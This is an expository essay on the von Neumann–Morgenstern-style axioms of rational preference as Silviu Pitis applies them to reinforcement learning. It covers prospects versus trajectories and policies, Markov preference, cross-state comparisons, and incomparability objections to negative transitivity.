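# The axioms of rational preference over prospects: asymmetry, negative transitivity, independence and continuity

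## What the four axioms say and what they are for

Asymmetry, negative transitivity, independence and continuity are conditions on the preferences of an agent that chooses under uncertainty. They belong to expected utility theory, the part of decision theory in which an agent ranks gambles by the average utility of their results. Economists have worked with conditions of this kind since the 1940s. More recently, researchers have used them in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the "agent", learns from experience how to collect as much reward as it can.

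Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, in which a reward's weight shrinks at a constant rate with each step of delay. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the computer scientist Silviu Pitis asked which preferences fit that description. Researchers use the model for open-ended tasks and for human preferences in general, but nobody had established that it suits them. It seems safe for games, where everyone agrees on what winning is. Researchers used a constant rate for practical reasons, because it makes exact theorems possible and a reward function is a compact way to specify a task. Economists had developed axioms for discounting, beginning with Tjalling Koopmans in 1960, but most of that work assumed that outcomes were certain and dealt with streams of consumption or income, where no agent has to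 act along the way.

Pitis listed conditions that a rational agent's preferences ought to meet and then derived the kind of reward and discounting they imply. The four axioms are the first conditions on his list.

### States, actions and rewards

Sutton and Barto (2018) introduce the basic vocabulary in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. At each time step, the agent is in some state and picks an action. The environment then moves the agent to a next state, possibly at random. The probabilities of the possible next states, called transition probabilities, depend only on the current state and the action.

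One example in the chapter is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. It has two states, high battery and low battery. In either state it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and with a low battery it can also go back and recharge. Searching with a high battery leaves it high with a certain probability and otherwise drains it to low. Searching with a low battery may run it flat, and then someone has to rescue the robot.

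A policy is a rule that gives the agent, at each point, either an action or a probability for each available action. The simplest policies depend only on the current state ("search when high, recharge when low"), and Pitis calls these stationary. He also allows policies that depend on the whole history so far. A trajectory is one realised sequence of states and actions, such as high, search, low, recharge, high, and so on without end. A process that stops, like a game, fits this definition if its final state repeats forever.

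The reward R(s, a) is a number attached to taking action a in state s. For the robot it might be 1 for each can and −3 for each rescue. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how much later rewards count. The total for a trajectory is

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0, only the first reward matters. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at every step forever, the discounted rewards sum to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Without discounting, that sum would be infinite, so γ is kept below 1 in tasks that never end, though γ = 1 can be used in tasks that do.

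The value of a policy in state s, written V(s), is the expected total when the agent starts in s and follows the policy from there. If the policy takes action a in s, and s′ stands for the random next state, then

V(s) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)].

This is the Bellman equation. The value now equals the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of what comes next, and γ is the same in every state and after every action.

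Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they support it with examples that work, such as a robot rewarded for forward motion or a chess program rewarded for winning, and they allow that the framework may not represent every problem usefully. Such examples cannot settle which preferences the model leaves out, because that requires a description of preferences that does not already contain a reward.

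Pitis therefore separates the decision process from the reward and discounting, which the textbook introduces together. A sequential decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and a distribution over starting states, with no reward. Adding a reward function R and a fixed discount factor γ turns it into a Markov decision process, or MDP. Because preferences concern the process without R and γ, we can ask mathematically whether any R and γ reproduce them.

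### The cliff walk

Pitis's own example is a walker who moves along the side of a cliff forever, always in the same direction. Three parallel paths run along it: high, middle and low. At each step the walker may stay on the current path or jump down one level, and can never climb back up. The process has three states, H, M and L, and five actions, labelled by the path the walker is on and the path that comes next:

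- HH, stay on the high path
- HM, drop from high to middle
- MM, stay on the middle path
- ML, drop from middle to low
- LL, stay on the low path

A walker on the low path has no choices left to make. Since every action has a certain result, a walker who starts on the high path and does not choose at random determines the whole future by choosing when, if ever, to drop to the middle path and then to the low path.

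Even this small example needs policies with memory. No deterministic stationary policy can carry out the plan "stay high for three steps, then drop to the middle and remain there", because the walker is in the same state H at each of those steps and would have to do the same thing every time.

In this counterexample, Pitis assigns several of these walks utilities that look unobjectionable and satisfy all of his axioms, but no MDP with these three states and a fixed discount factor reproduces those utilities.

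### Prospects, lotteries and preference

The agent compares prospects. A prospect (s, Π) is the random course of events that results from starting in state s and following policy Π. It includes the starting state because a policy that is good in one state may be bad in another. "Start on the high path and stay there" and "start on the middle path and drop at once" are both prospects.

The axioms also require gambles between prospects. A prospect lottery is a probability distribution over prospects with finite support, meaning that only finitely many prospects have positive probability. An average over such a lottery is a finite sum, so convergence is not an issue at this stage. For example, if a coin toss decides whether the walker starts on the high path and stays there or starts on the low path, the walker faces a lottery over two prospects. A single prospect counts as a lottery that gives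 that prospect with certainty.

For lotteries p and q and a probability α, the mixture αp + (1−α)q gives p with probability α and q otherwise. The mixture is itself a lottery over prospects, with the probabilities multiplied through. For example, let m be the even mixture ½p + ½q. Then a gamble that gives m with probability 0.4 and q with probability 0.6 is the lottery 0.2p + 0.8q, and this notation does not show how many stages the gamble had.

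One relation on these lotteries is primitive. Strict preference, p ≻ q, says that p is better than q. Pitis defines the other two relations from it:

- weak preference, p ≽ q, holds when q ≻ p does not;
- indifference, p ~ q, holds when neither p ≻ q nor q ≻ p does.

So indifference is simply the absence of a strict preference in either direction, whatever the reason for the absence.

### The axioms

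Let p, q and r be any prospect lotteries.

1. Asymmetry: if p ≻ q, then not q ≻ p. Two lotteries cannot each be better than the other.
2. Negative transitivity: if not p ≻ q and not q ≻ r, then not p ≻ r. Going from r to q and from q to p, two steps that each bring no improvement cannot add up to an improvement.
3. Independence: if p ≻ q and α is above 0 and at most 1, then αp + (1−α)r ≻ αq + (1−α)r. A better lottery stays better when the same third lottery replaces an equal share of both sides.
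4. Continuity: if p ≻ q ≻ r, then there are α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that αp + (1−α)r ≻ q ≻ βp + (1−β)r. Some gamble between the best and the worst of the three beats the middle one, and some such gamble loses to it.

The independence condition excludes α = 0 because both sides would then be r, and asymmetry rules out r ≻ r. The continuity condition excludes α = 1 and β = 0 because with those values it would only repeat the assumption that p ≻ q ≻ r.

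Asymmetry and negative transitivity do not involve probabilities. They would apply equally well to a ranking of fixed objects, and on their own they give only an order. Independence and continuity use probabilities to relate the ranking of gambles to the ranking of what the gambles contain. All four axioms are static, meaning that they constrain an agent's preferences at one time and do not cover what the agent will prefer later.

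The four axioms exclude certain combinations of preferences, but they don't specify which prospect is best. A walker who likes the high path best can satisfy all four, and so can one who likes the low path best or one who is indifferent between all prospects.

The theory behind the four axioms goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Pitis takes its modern form from David Kreps's textbook *Notes on the Theory of Choice* (1988), with small changes of context. *Decision Behavior* (Davies, 2007), a set of Stanford course notes that also follows Kreps, likewise begins by defining strict preference as an asymmetric and negatively transitive relation, and introduces indifference afterwards. The axioms lead to Kreps's version of the expected utility theorem, by which preferences satisfy all four exactly when they rank every lottery by the expected value of some function U on prospects.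 This equivalence lets Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, combine the four into a single axiom named "VNM Expected Utility", after von Neumann and Morgenstern, though he applies it there to a narrower class of prospects.

A utility for whole prospects is still not a reward for single steps. U might assign a number to each endless walk along the cliff without those numbers breaking up into contributions from one step after another. To get that far, Pitis added three axioms that bear on how a policy plays out over time:

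- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: two policies that produce the same process from a given state are equally good there. From the high path, "stay high, and if ever on the middle path remain there" and "stay high, and if ever on the middle path drop" lead to the same walk.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks plans the same way before an action and after it.
- Horizon continuity: as the agent follows one policy for longer and longer before switching to another, the utility approaches that of never switching.

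With these he derived a reward and a discount that can both depend on the state and the action. The preferences in every standard MDP satisfy all seven axioms, but the cliff walk shows that preferences can satisfy the axioms without fitting a standard MDP. His answer to the opening question is therefore that standard MDPs cover only some of the preferences the axioms allow.

### A standard for preferences, and how people in fact choose

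The four axioms concern what preferences ought to be like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) explains that descriptive decision theory tries to account for the choices people are disposed to make, while normative decision theory concerns the choices they ought to be disposed to make. The encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* entry calls the normative project a minimal account of rationality, because it covers only how preferences should relate to one another, not which desires are appropriate. *The normative decision theory in economics* (2019) observes that expected utility theory has been treated as descriptive, as normative and as both since early in its history.

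Conditions like these describe people poorly. Davies recounts a 1969 experiment by Amos Tversky in which subjects compared college applicants two at a time, using scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky suspected that people decide by intellectual ability when the gap in it is large, and by the other scores when the gap is small. Someone who chooses that way can prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, but also E to A. Asymmetry and negative transitivity together rule out such a cycle. A model of this kind fitted 11 of the 15 test subjects better than a transitive one did, and none of them noticed anything odd in their answers. The result shows that the pattern can occur, but it is weak evidence of how common the pattern is, because the sample is small and Tversky built the sets of applicants around thresholds he had estimated beforehand.

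Asymmetry also appears to fail in another study that Davies describes. Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman (1990) offered people delayed payments, for example $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. Subjects chose the earlier payment 74 percent of the time. But when asked for the smallest immediate sum they would accept in exchange for each payment, they put the higher price on the earlier one only 25 percent of the time. If both answers express preferences, many subjects preferred each option to the other. Davies also gives a different reading, on which people have no settled preference until someone asks, and then form one guided by whatever the question makes salient.

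Pitis accepts such findings but does not think they count against a normative axiom. He regards people's departures from rationality as a necessary result of their limited powers of reasoning. He is more explicit about this in the 2026 paper, where he introduces further axioms for agents that choose at random. R. Duncan Luce had sought to model human choice in 1959, but Pitis says he uses his own axioms prescriptively, to constrain what an agent should do.

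This reply defends the axioms against surveys of behaviour but does not show that they are correct. An objection to a normative axiom has to be a case where someone who fully understands the choice and has made no mistake would still have good reason to violate the axiom. Pitis says little about such cases. He calls the four axioms classics that decision theorists have debated at length, finds asymmetry natural once the objects of preference are properly chosen, and declines to argue for negative transitivity, independence and continuity.

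The axioms matter in practice for reinforcement learning because the preferences need not be the agent's own. Pitis derives them from the agent's designer, who has to decide what the agent should pursue. If the designer's considered preferences violate even one of the four axioms, no utility function whose expected value the agent maximises can capture them, and no choice of rewards within an ordinary MDP will fix this.

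## What is compared, a starting state together with a policy

Pitis chose prospects as the objects of preference, rather than the simpler options of trajectories alone or policies alone, because he wanted asymmetry to hold. He argued that, without further assumptions, an agent can prefer one trajectory to another and also prefer the second to the first, and that the same is true of policies.

### Trajectories

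The argument about trajectories runs as follows.

1. A trajectory is one realised course of events, so chance has already settled everything that was uncertain along the way.
2. The agent may have run a risk that never came true. To judge the trajectory by that risk, we would have to know how the agent would have behaved if things had gone wrong, and a trajectory does not include this.
3. We can compare trajectories by what did happen or by what could have happened, and it is unclear which comparison a preference between trajectories expresses.
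4. The two comparisons can rank the same pair in opposite orders.
5. So unless an extra assumption picks one of them, p ≻ q and q ≻ p can both hold.

Pitis leaves step 4 implicit, but a hiker's choice between two routes illustrates it. Getting home is worth 10 to the hiker, and each hour of walking subtracts 1. The road takes five hours, for a total of 5. The shortcut takes two hours, for a total of 8, but one time in ten the hiker falls into a gully. If the hiker took the shortcut and got home safely, then judged by what happened, the shortcut was better than the road, 8 to 5. Judged by what could have happened, the answer depends on what the hiker would have done in the gully, which the successful trajectory does not show. If the hiker would have sat and waited for rescue, for a total of −100, the shortcut was worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−100) = −2.8 on average, and the road was better. If the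 hiker would have climbed out and got home late, for a total of −10, the shortcut was worth 6.2 on average and was the better choice.

Researchers who learn rewards from human judgments have built rival models from the two standards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) illustrates them with two segments, or short stretches of a trajectory. In one, a car speeds towards a brick wall and the segment ends just before the crash. In the other, a car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The "partial return" model adds up the rewards within each segment, so it ranks the first car higher because it has not hit anything yet. The "regret" model ranks the second higher because it measures how far each segment falls short of optimal behaviour. The paper suggests that most readers would probably side with regret.

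In that example the disagreement depends partly on where the segment stops, since a slightly longer first segment would include the crash. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) states that the two models agree when the environment involves no chance, both segments run until the task is over, and both start in the same state. So if we compare complete trajectories from a single state, Pitis's ambiguity can arise only if the environment involves chance. On the cliff walk, every action has a fixed result, so a walk from the high path is equivalent to a prospect without random choices, and the objection does not apply.

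One could also choose a standard and keep to it. Someone who always adds up rewards will never prefer each of two trajectories to the other. Pitis can accept this, because he claims only that asymmetry fails without additional assumptions, and a rule for adding up rewards is an additional assumption. Making that assumption is a problem here, because he wants to find out whether rewards can represent the preferences at all.

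Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, extends the doubt to independence. He notes that people often consider what else might have happened when they judge a trajectory, so it is unclear that their judgments should satisfy either axiom. Some axiom sets, such as the one in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), nevertheless start from histories. Pitis would instead start from preferences over prospects, use the axioms to obtain a reward and a discount, and then derive preferences over trajectories by adding up the discounted rewards.

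*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) studies statistical decisions in which utility depends on what would have happened under the decision not taken. A doctor has such a utility if she counts a death caused by a new drug as worse than a death that the drug would have prevented. Critics had objected that such preferences violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The paper shows that these preferences can violate the axioms when we describe each option only by its realised outcomes, but satisfy them when the description also includes the outcomes of the other decisions. It then states the assumption that those other outcomes make no difference as a separate axiom, called the irrelevance of counterfactual outcomes.

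This supports Pitis's strategy of changing the objects before giving up the axiom, but his prospects include only the ways the chosen policy might turn out, not what a different policy would have led to. An agent that regrets the options it turned down would need still richer objects.

The set of all trajectories also contains sequences that no policy could produce. Pitis gives the example of a chess game in which the move e4 is repeated forever, and sees no sense in asking a chess agent to evaluate it. Prospects don't have this problem because the environment's transition probabilities generate them.

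### Policies

A policy on its own covers the risks that a trajectory leaves out, but it does not fix where the agent is. Pitis imagines a process with two disconnected regions, so that an agent in one can never reach the other. Suppose that policy π₁ always goes left and policy π₂ always goes right, with these values:

| Start | π₁ (left) | π₂ (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Region A | 10 | 4 |
| Region B | 1 | 6 |

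An agent prefers π₁ to π₂ when it is in region A, and π₂ to π₁ when it is in region B. If its preferences are over policies alone, then both π₁ ≻ π₂ and π₂ ≻ π₁ are true of it.

Averaging over the starting states gives a single ranking before the process begins. If the process begins in A with probability q, then π₁ is worth 10q + (1 − q) = 1 + 9q, and π₂ is worth 4q + 6(1 − q) = 6 − 2q. The two are equal at q = 5/11, and π₁ is better whenever q is higher. With q = ½, π₁ is worth 5.5 and π₂ is worth 5. But once the agent is in region B, π₂ is better, whatever q was. As Pitis says, the ranking depends on the current distribution of states and not just the initial one.

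Both problems go away if we compare pairs (s, Π). The state s settles which region the agent is in, and the policy Π settles what the agent would do in the gully. In the hiking example there are now three prospects to rank: take the road (5), take the shortcut and climb out after a fall (6.2), and take the shortcut and wait after a fall (−2.8). No chance event has happened yet in any of them. Pitis compares prospects in this respect to the "temporal lotteries" of the economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus. (In 2026 Pitis allowed only deterministic policies and spoke of "base prospects".)

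### Preferences that ignore the past

A pair (s, Π) does not include how an agent reached s. Two agents in the same state with the same policies available may rank those policies differently because they arrived by different routes. Pitis rules this out by assuming Markov preference, which means that preferences over prospects do not depend on the time or on the history so far. Without this assumption, asymmetry could fail for prospects as it did for policies. He gives four ways to justify the assumption.

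- We can restrict attention to the moment before anything has happened, when there is no history to depend on. Pitis calls this justification trivial. It also gives us little to work with later on, because dynamic consistency compares an agent's preferences before an action with its preferences afterwards.
- Certain preference structures imply it, including those of a standard Markov decision process. That helps only if we already accept such a structure.
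- We can treat it as a constraint on how we build agents. DQN, an agent that learned to play Atari games, was restricted in this way. This makes the assumption realistic for some machines, but it gives no reason to think that the preferences we want to represent ignore the past.
- We can redefine the states so that the assumption comes out true.

The last of these matters most, since it does not require the original preferences to ignore anything. Pitis starts with "historical prospects", which pair a whole history with the policy the agent follows from its final state. He expects little resistance to asymmetry here, because a historical prospect includes everything that has happened. He then groups histories together if they end in the same state and the agent ranks all policies the same way after each of them. Each group becomes one state of a new, "internal" decision process. The actions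 are the same as before, and the environment still determines what happens next. An agent in a given internal state always ranks policies the same way, however it got there.

An example from the 2023 paper illustrates the construction. An agent has a single state and chooses every day between work and play. Play gives a reward of 0.5 that day, and the agent discounts future play by a factor of 0.5 per day. Work gives 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Let P be the discounted total from play and W the discounted total from work, and suppose that on the first day the agent ranks plans by P + W. Working forever gives a total of W = 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3. Playing once and then working forever gives P = 0.5 and W = 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, for a total of 3.2, the highest of the four plans below.

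The agent plays on the first day and intends to work from the second. But if it ranks plans by P + W again on the second day, one more day of play looks best again. The same happens every day, so the agent plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans. Pitis calls this the Procrastinator's Peril. The agent never carries out its plan because its preferences satisfy Markov preference in its one state.

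To keep to the plan, the agent must rank plans differently on the second day. From the first day's point of view, a continuation that starts on day two contributes 0.5P + 0.9W, because a day's delay costs play half its value and work only a tenth. So suppose the agent ranks continuations by that sum instead:

| Plan from today | P + W (day one) | 0.5P + 0.9W (day two) |
|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 | 0.50 |
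| Work forever | 3.00 | 2.70 |
| Play once, then work | 3.20 | 2.68 |
| Play twice, then work | 3.18 | 2.56 |

On the first day, playing gains 0.5 and gives up 0.3 of work, so the agent plays. On the second day, with the new weights, playing gains 0.25 and gives up 0.27, so the agent works. The physical state is the same on both days, but the ranking of "work forever" and "play once, then work" has reversed. The ranking therefore depends on history, even if only through the number of days that have passed.

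The grouping rule puts the two possible first-day histories, work and play, in a single group, because the second day's weights are 0.5 and 0.9 either way. It puts histories of different lengths in different groups, because after t days the weights are 0.5ᵗ and 0.9ᵗ, so play counts for less and less relative to work. The internal process therefore has a separate state for each day, and Markov preference holds in it. The plan that had looked like a policy with memory becomes "play in the first internal state, work in all the others", which is stationary because it depends only on the current state.

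The drawback is that one physical state becomes infinitely many internal ones. Pitis noted in 2019 that there may be uncountably many internal states even when the original process is finite. But a shorter description is often possible. In the 2023 paper, he adds one running number to the state for each objective (here, work and play), which takes far less memory than storing whole histories.

Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, uses a stricter rule for grouping histories, in a setting where an agent plans its consumption over finitely many periods. Two histories are equivalent only if they have the same current state and the agent is indifferent between following any given plan after one and following it after the other. They must also remain equivalent when the same further step is added to both.

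Pitis's and Haskell's rules differ when two histories lead to the same ranking of plans but one leaves the agent worse off. Haskell mentions comparing the same plan after a traumatic past and after an elating one. If the agent ranks plans identically after both, Pitis's rule merges the two histories, while Haskell's keeps them apart if the agent would rather follow the plan after the happier past. Pitis's rule also has no clause about further steps, so guaranteeing that merged histories stay merged after further steps requires another assumption, such as dynamic consistency.

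### Actions that never come up

The pair (s, Π) also contains too much, because a policy includes instructions for situations that can never arise from s. Two policies that differ only in these instructions form different pairs with s, and none of the four axioms prevents an agent from strictly preferring one pair to the other. Pitis therefore added the axiom that unrealisable actions are irrelevant, which makes the agent indifferent between such pairs.

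He needs it to define the utility of taking an action. Consider a walker on the high path who drops to the middle path and follows policy Π from then on. The full policy for the first step also specifies what the walker would do at that moment on the middle path and on the low path. These instructions have no effect, because the walker is on the high path. They can be filled in two deterministic ways (stay or drop on the middle path, with only one action available on the low path) and infinitely many random ones. If the agent's preferences could depend on them, "the utility of dropping now and then following Π" would not be a single number, and we could not derive a reward for the action.

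The axiom applies only to actions that have no chance of occurring. It doesn't cover the hiker's plan for the gully, because a fall has a probability of 0.1. The plan affects the random process even on days when the hiker gets home safely, and the agent is free to care about it.

In 2023 Pitis dropped the axiom and instead defined a prospect as the random process itself. A pair of state and policy is now only a way of describing a prospect. Two pairs that generate the same process therefore describe the same prospect, and asymmetry rules out strictly preferring a prospect to itself. This is tidier, but it assumes just as much as the axiom did. Suppose someone cares about an agent's dispositions for their own sake, and prefers an agent that would keep a promise even in circumstances that can never arise. That person could reject the 2019 axiom, but cannot express the preference under the 2023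 definition.

### Comparisons across states

The most vulnerable part of the set-up is the range of comparisons it requires. As Pitis himself points out, an agent inside a decision process only chooses between prospects that start in its current state. A walker on the low path, for example, never chooses whether to start on the high path instead. Yet the axioms apply to all prospects and to lotteries between them, so the walker must have preferences between starting low and starting high.

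If we did without these comparisons and applied the axioms separately in each state, every state would have its own utility function, and nothing would connect the scales. Suppose that an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. Policy Π is worth 10 from X and 0 from Y, while policy Ω is worth 4 from X and 5 from Y. Π has the higher average, 5 to 4.5. But if the scale at Y is independent of the scale at X, we can double all the numbers at Y without changing any preference there, and then Ω has the higher average, 7 to 5.

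Actual choices can settle part of this. Before taking the action, the agent can choose whether to follow Π or Ω afterwards, and both options start in its current state. That choice reveals how it weighs a gain at X against a loss at Y, but not whether it would rather be at X or at Y. If we add 100 to every utility at Y, both policies' averages go up by 50 and their ranking stays the same. Letting the agent choose between going to X and going to Y doesn't settle the matter either, because its choice may reflect what it thinks of the two journeys as well as the destinations.

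Other work uses comparisons of this kind for much the same reason. Koch and his co-authors ask for preferences between policies in different populations because, within one population, many combinations of utilities and probabilities fit the same ranking. Their example is a government that can afford to introduce a policy in only one of two cities, and so has to choose across states. Haskell likewise begins with preferences that compare plans after different histories, and notes that a separate ranking for each history would leave no easy way to compare them. Both explain what the comparisons contribute, but they do not show that a rational agent must be able to make them.

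Pitis replies with a thought experiment from moral philosophy. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls each asked which arrangement of society people would choose if they did not know their own position in it. Rawls called this choosing from behind a "veil of ignorance". Pitis imagines a state outside the process, where the agent chooses between lotteries over prospects before it knows where it will start. In that state, starting on the high path and starting on the low path are two options in a single choice.

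Pitis explained how this works in 2023. We place an imaginary state s₀ in front of each real one and compare "s₀, then s₁, then Π" with "s₀, then s₂, then Π". These options start in the same state, so an agent could in principle choose between them. Under Markov preference the past makes no difference, so we can then delete s₀ and compare (s₁, Π) with (s₂, Π). The reply therefore depends on Markov preference. Where preferences depend on history, as in the Procrastinator's Peril, we would have to use historical prospects in the thought experiment instead. Pitis mentions that possibility but leaves open how best to compare utilities across states in such cases, and he stresses that this is a normative question.

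Pitis also gives a less hypothetical version of the reply. The agent's designer, who supplies the preferences, does face something like this choice, because a designer can set the agent's internal state, which holds its beliefs about what has happened so far, to anything. The designer may be unsure which hardware settings correspond to which histories, and so is to some extent behind a veil. This works fairly well for internal states but less well for external ones, which Pitis concedes are outside the designer's control. A designer can decide what the walker remembers but not which path it is standing on. Pitis claims only that his approach is slightly less hypothetical than earlier ones, which asked for preferences over lotteries that no agent ever faces.

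### Asking people

To use the axioms, a designer has to find out what the preferences are, and Pitis admits that there is no obvious way to express preferences over abstract prospects. Preference-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from human judgments instead of a hand-written reward, has people compare things they can look at. Pitis lists studies that asked for preferences between actions in a given state, between whole policies, between complete trajectories and between partial trajectories. He argues that none of these kinds of preference is guaranteed to be asymmetric without further assumptions, which the studies do not always state.

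The regret model is one example of such an assumption. Without chance, the regret of a segment is the best value attainable from its first state, minus the sum of the segment's rewards and the best value attainable from its last state. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* points out that if two segments begin in the same state, the value of that state cancels out of the comparison. If they begin in different states, the values don't cancel, and the person's answer depends partly on how good each starting state was. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) reports that regret describes human preferences better than partial return does, although the dominant approach assumes partial return. If that is right, people do consider what could have happened, as Pitis suspected.

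Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, agree that we cannot ask people to compare lotteries over infinite trajectories, because a person cannot take in even one. They ask what people consider when comparing short ones. In their example, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure quickly, and each step has a reward of −1. Trajectory A goes one step to the left and trajectory B takes two steps, so A has the higher partial return. Someone who thinks the left side is a dead end will still prefer B, while someone who thinks a robot leaving on the left comes back on the right will prefer A. Both want the robot to reach the treasure quickly, but they disagree about what will happen next.

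Marklund and Van Roy therefore assume that a person mentally continues each partial trajectory, using some policy and some picture of the environment, and compares the resulting lotteries over infinite futures. In Pitis's terms, the person fills in the rest of the prospect. Their model scores a partial trajectory by its rewards plus the person's own estimate of the value of its final state, so mistaken beliefs affect the estimate but not the reward. The regret model assumes that the person knows the environment, so mistaken beliefs can distort the inferred reward. If someone picks A because they wrongly believe that the grid wraps around, an agent that uses the regret model with the correct layout would infer a large reward on the left.

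Under Marklund and Van Roy's assumptions, a reward that explains a person's choices between fragments also explains that person's preferences between whole lotteries. Pitis lacks this kind of link between observable choices and abstract preferences. But Marklund and Van Roy take it as an axiom that some reward function represents the preferences over lotteries, though they say this could be derived from more basic axioms. Their method can recover a reward from people whose preferences fit one, without justifying the assumption that they do.

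## The ordering axioms, asymmetry and negative transitivity

Asymmetry and negative transitivity turn an agent's preferences between pairs of lotteries into a single ranking, which may contain ties. Asymmetry only rules out preferring p to q while also preferring q to p. Negative transitivity resembles, but is stronger than, the familiar rule that anyone who prefers p to q and q to r also prefers p to r. It requires the agent to have a settled view of how any two lotteries compare, and most objections to the two axioms are objections to this requirement.

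Asymmetry is easy to confuse with irreflexivity and antisymmetry. Irreflexivity means that p ≻ p never holds. Asymmetry implies irreflexivity, because setting q = p in the axiom gives "if p ≻ p, then not p ≻ p". Irreflexivity does not imply asymmetry. A walker who prefers the high path to the low path and the low path to the high path, but neither path to itself, satisfies irreflexivity and violates asymmetry. Antisymmetry means that if a relation holds in both directions between p and q, then p and q are the same object, as with "at least as large as" among numbers. If weak preference were antisymmetric, an agent could never be indifferent between two different lotteries, a restriction that none of the four axioms imposes.

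Whether preferences can violate asymmetry depends on whether we start from weak or strict preference. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) starts from weak preference and defines "p is preferred to q" as "p is at least as preferred as q, and q is not at least as preferred as p". Nobody can violate asymmetry under that definition. He needs a separate axiom, completeness, by which at least one of any two lotteries is at least as preferred as the other. Pitis starts from strict preference, so preferences can violate asymmetry, and completeness is not on the list of axioms by name.

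### From pairs to a ranking

Pitis (2023) notes without proof that ≻ is asymmetric and negatively transitive if and only if ≽ is complete and transitive. The proofs are short, because p ≽ q is defined as "not q ≻ p".

- Asymmetry of ≻ is completeness of ≽. Completeness requires that p ≽ q or q ≽ p for every pair. Written out, this says "not q ≻ p, or not p ≻ q", which excludes exactly the case where p ≻ q and q ≻ p both hold.
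- Negative transitivity of ≻ is transitivity of ≽. Transitivity requires that if r ≽ q and q ≽ p, then r ≽ p. Written out, this says "if not q ≻ r and not p ≻ q, then not p ≻ r", which is the axiom with its two conditions in the other order.

Negative transitivity is often easier to use in its contrapositive form: if an agent strictly prefers p to r (p ≻ r), then every lottery q is worse than p (p ≻ q), better than r (q ≻ r), or both.

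Asymmetry and negative transitivity together imply that ≻ is transitive. Suppose p ≻ q and q ≻ r. By the contrapositive of negative transitivity, p ≻ q implies that either p ≻ r or r ≻ q. Asymmetry excludes r ≻ q, because q ≻ r, so p ≻ r. This also rules out cycles, since asymmetry and p ≻ r exclude r ≻ p.

Indifference is transitive too. If p ~ q and q ~ r, the agent does not strictly prefer p to q or q to r, so by negative transitivity the agent does not strictly prefer p to r. The same reasoning shows that the agent does not strictly prefer r to p, so p ~ r. Lotteries therefore fall into levels, where the agent is indifferent between all the lotteries on one level and prefers each of them to every lottery on any lower level.

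Neither axiom implies the other. If an agent strictly preferred every lottery to every lottery, including itself, asymmetry would fail for every pair. Negative transitivity would hold vacuously, because "not p ≻ q" would never be true. Preferences that satisfy asymmetry but violate negative transitivity are much more common, and reasonable people can have them.

### Options that are hard to compare

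Pitis counts any absence of strict preference as indifference, so negative transitivity requires that absence to behave like equality. Someone without a preference can satisfy the axiom if the options are equally good, but usually not if they are too different to compare.

A standard example, which Gustafsson discusses in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, compares a career as a clarinettist with a career in law. Suppose that a student prefers neither. Call the clarinet career A, the law career B, and the clarinet career with a slightly higher salary A+. The student obviously prefers A+ to A. But the small rise doesn't settle the choice of career, so the student still has no preference between A+ and B. This gives

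1. A+ ≻ A,
2. not A+ ≻ B,
3. not B ≻ A.

The second and third lines imply, by negative transitivity, that A+ is not better than A, which contradicts the first line. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument and usually direct it against completeness.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) points out that someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer one of them if a dollar is added to it. He contrasts this with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, where adding a dollar to the egg may leave the owner as undecided as before. He and Gustafsson call this second case a "preferential gap". It remains after some small improvements to one option, whereas any such improvement turns indifference into preference.

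This sensitivity to small improvements gives the distinction between ties and gaps its practical content. Gustafsson notes that if we took a complete ranking and relabelled every tie as a gap, the agent would act as before. We could not express the relabelling in Pitis's notation, which uses ~ for both attitudes. A small improvement reveals the difference, because a gap that persists after the improvement violates negative transitivity.

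It is less clear whether the example shows that the student finds the careers incomparable. To conclude that, we have to assume that if the student were indifferent between them, the extra salary would create a preference, and someone who doubts that indifference is transitive may reject that assumption. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) shows that the argument is one of three variants with the same conclusion, and derives the exact rationality conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness. It also argues that they need not create any problem for rational choice. Lines 1 to 3 contradict Pitis's axiom whatever the reason for the student's indecision.

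Gaps also arise when an agent has several objectives. Imagine a household robot that serves Alice and Bob, an example Pitis uses when he discusses combining preferences. Write (3, 1) for an outcome worth 3 to Alice and 1 to Bob. The robot's designer does not want to trade one person's good against the other's, so the robot prefers an outcome only if it is at least as good for both and better for one. Economists call this ranking by dominance. Now compare (3, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0):

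- (3, 1) ≻ (2, 0), because both Alice and Bob do better;
- not (3, 1) ≻ (1, 2), because Bob does worse;
- not (1, 2) ≻ (2, 0), because Alice does worse.

Negative transitivity fails again. The dominance ranking is asymmetric and transitive, so the robot's preferences contain no cycle or contradiction, but they don't give (1, 2) a position in the ranking.

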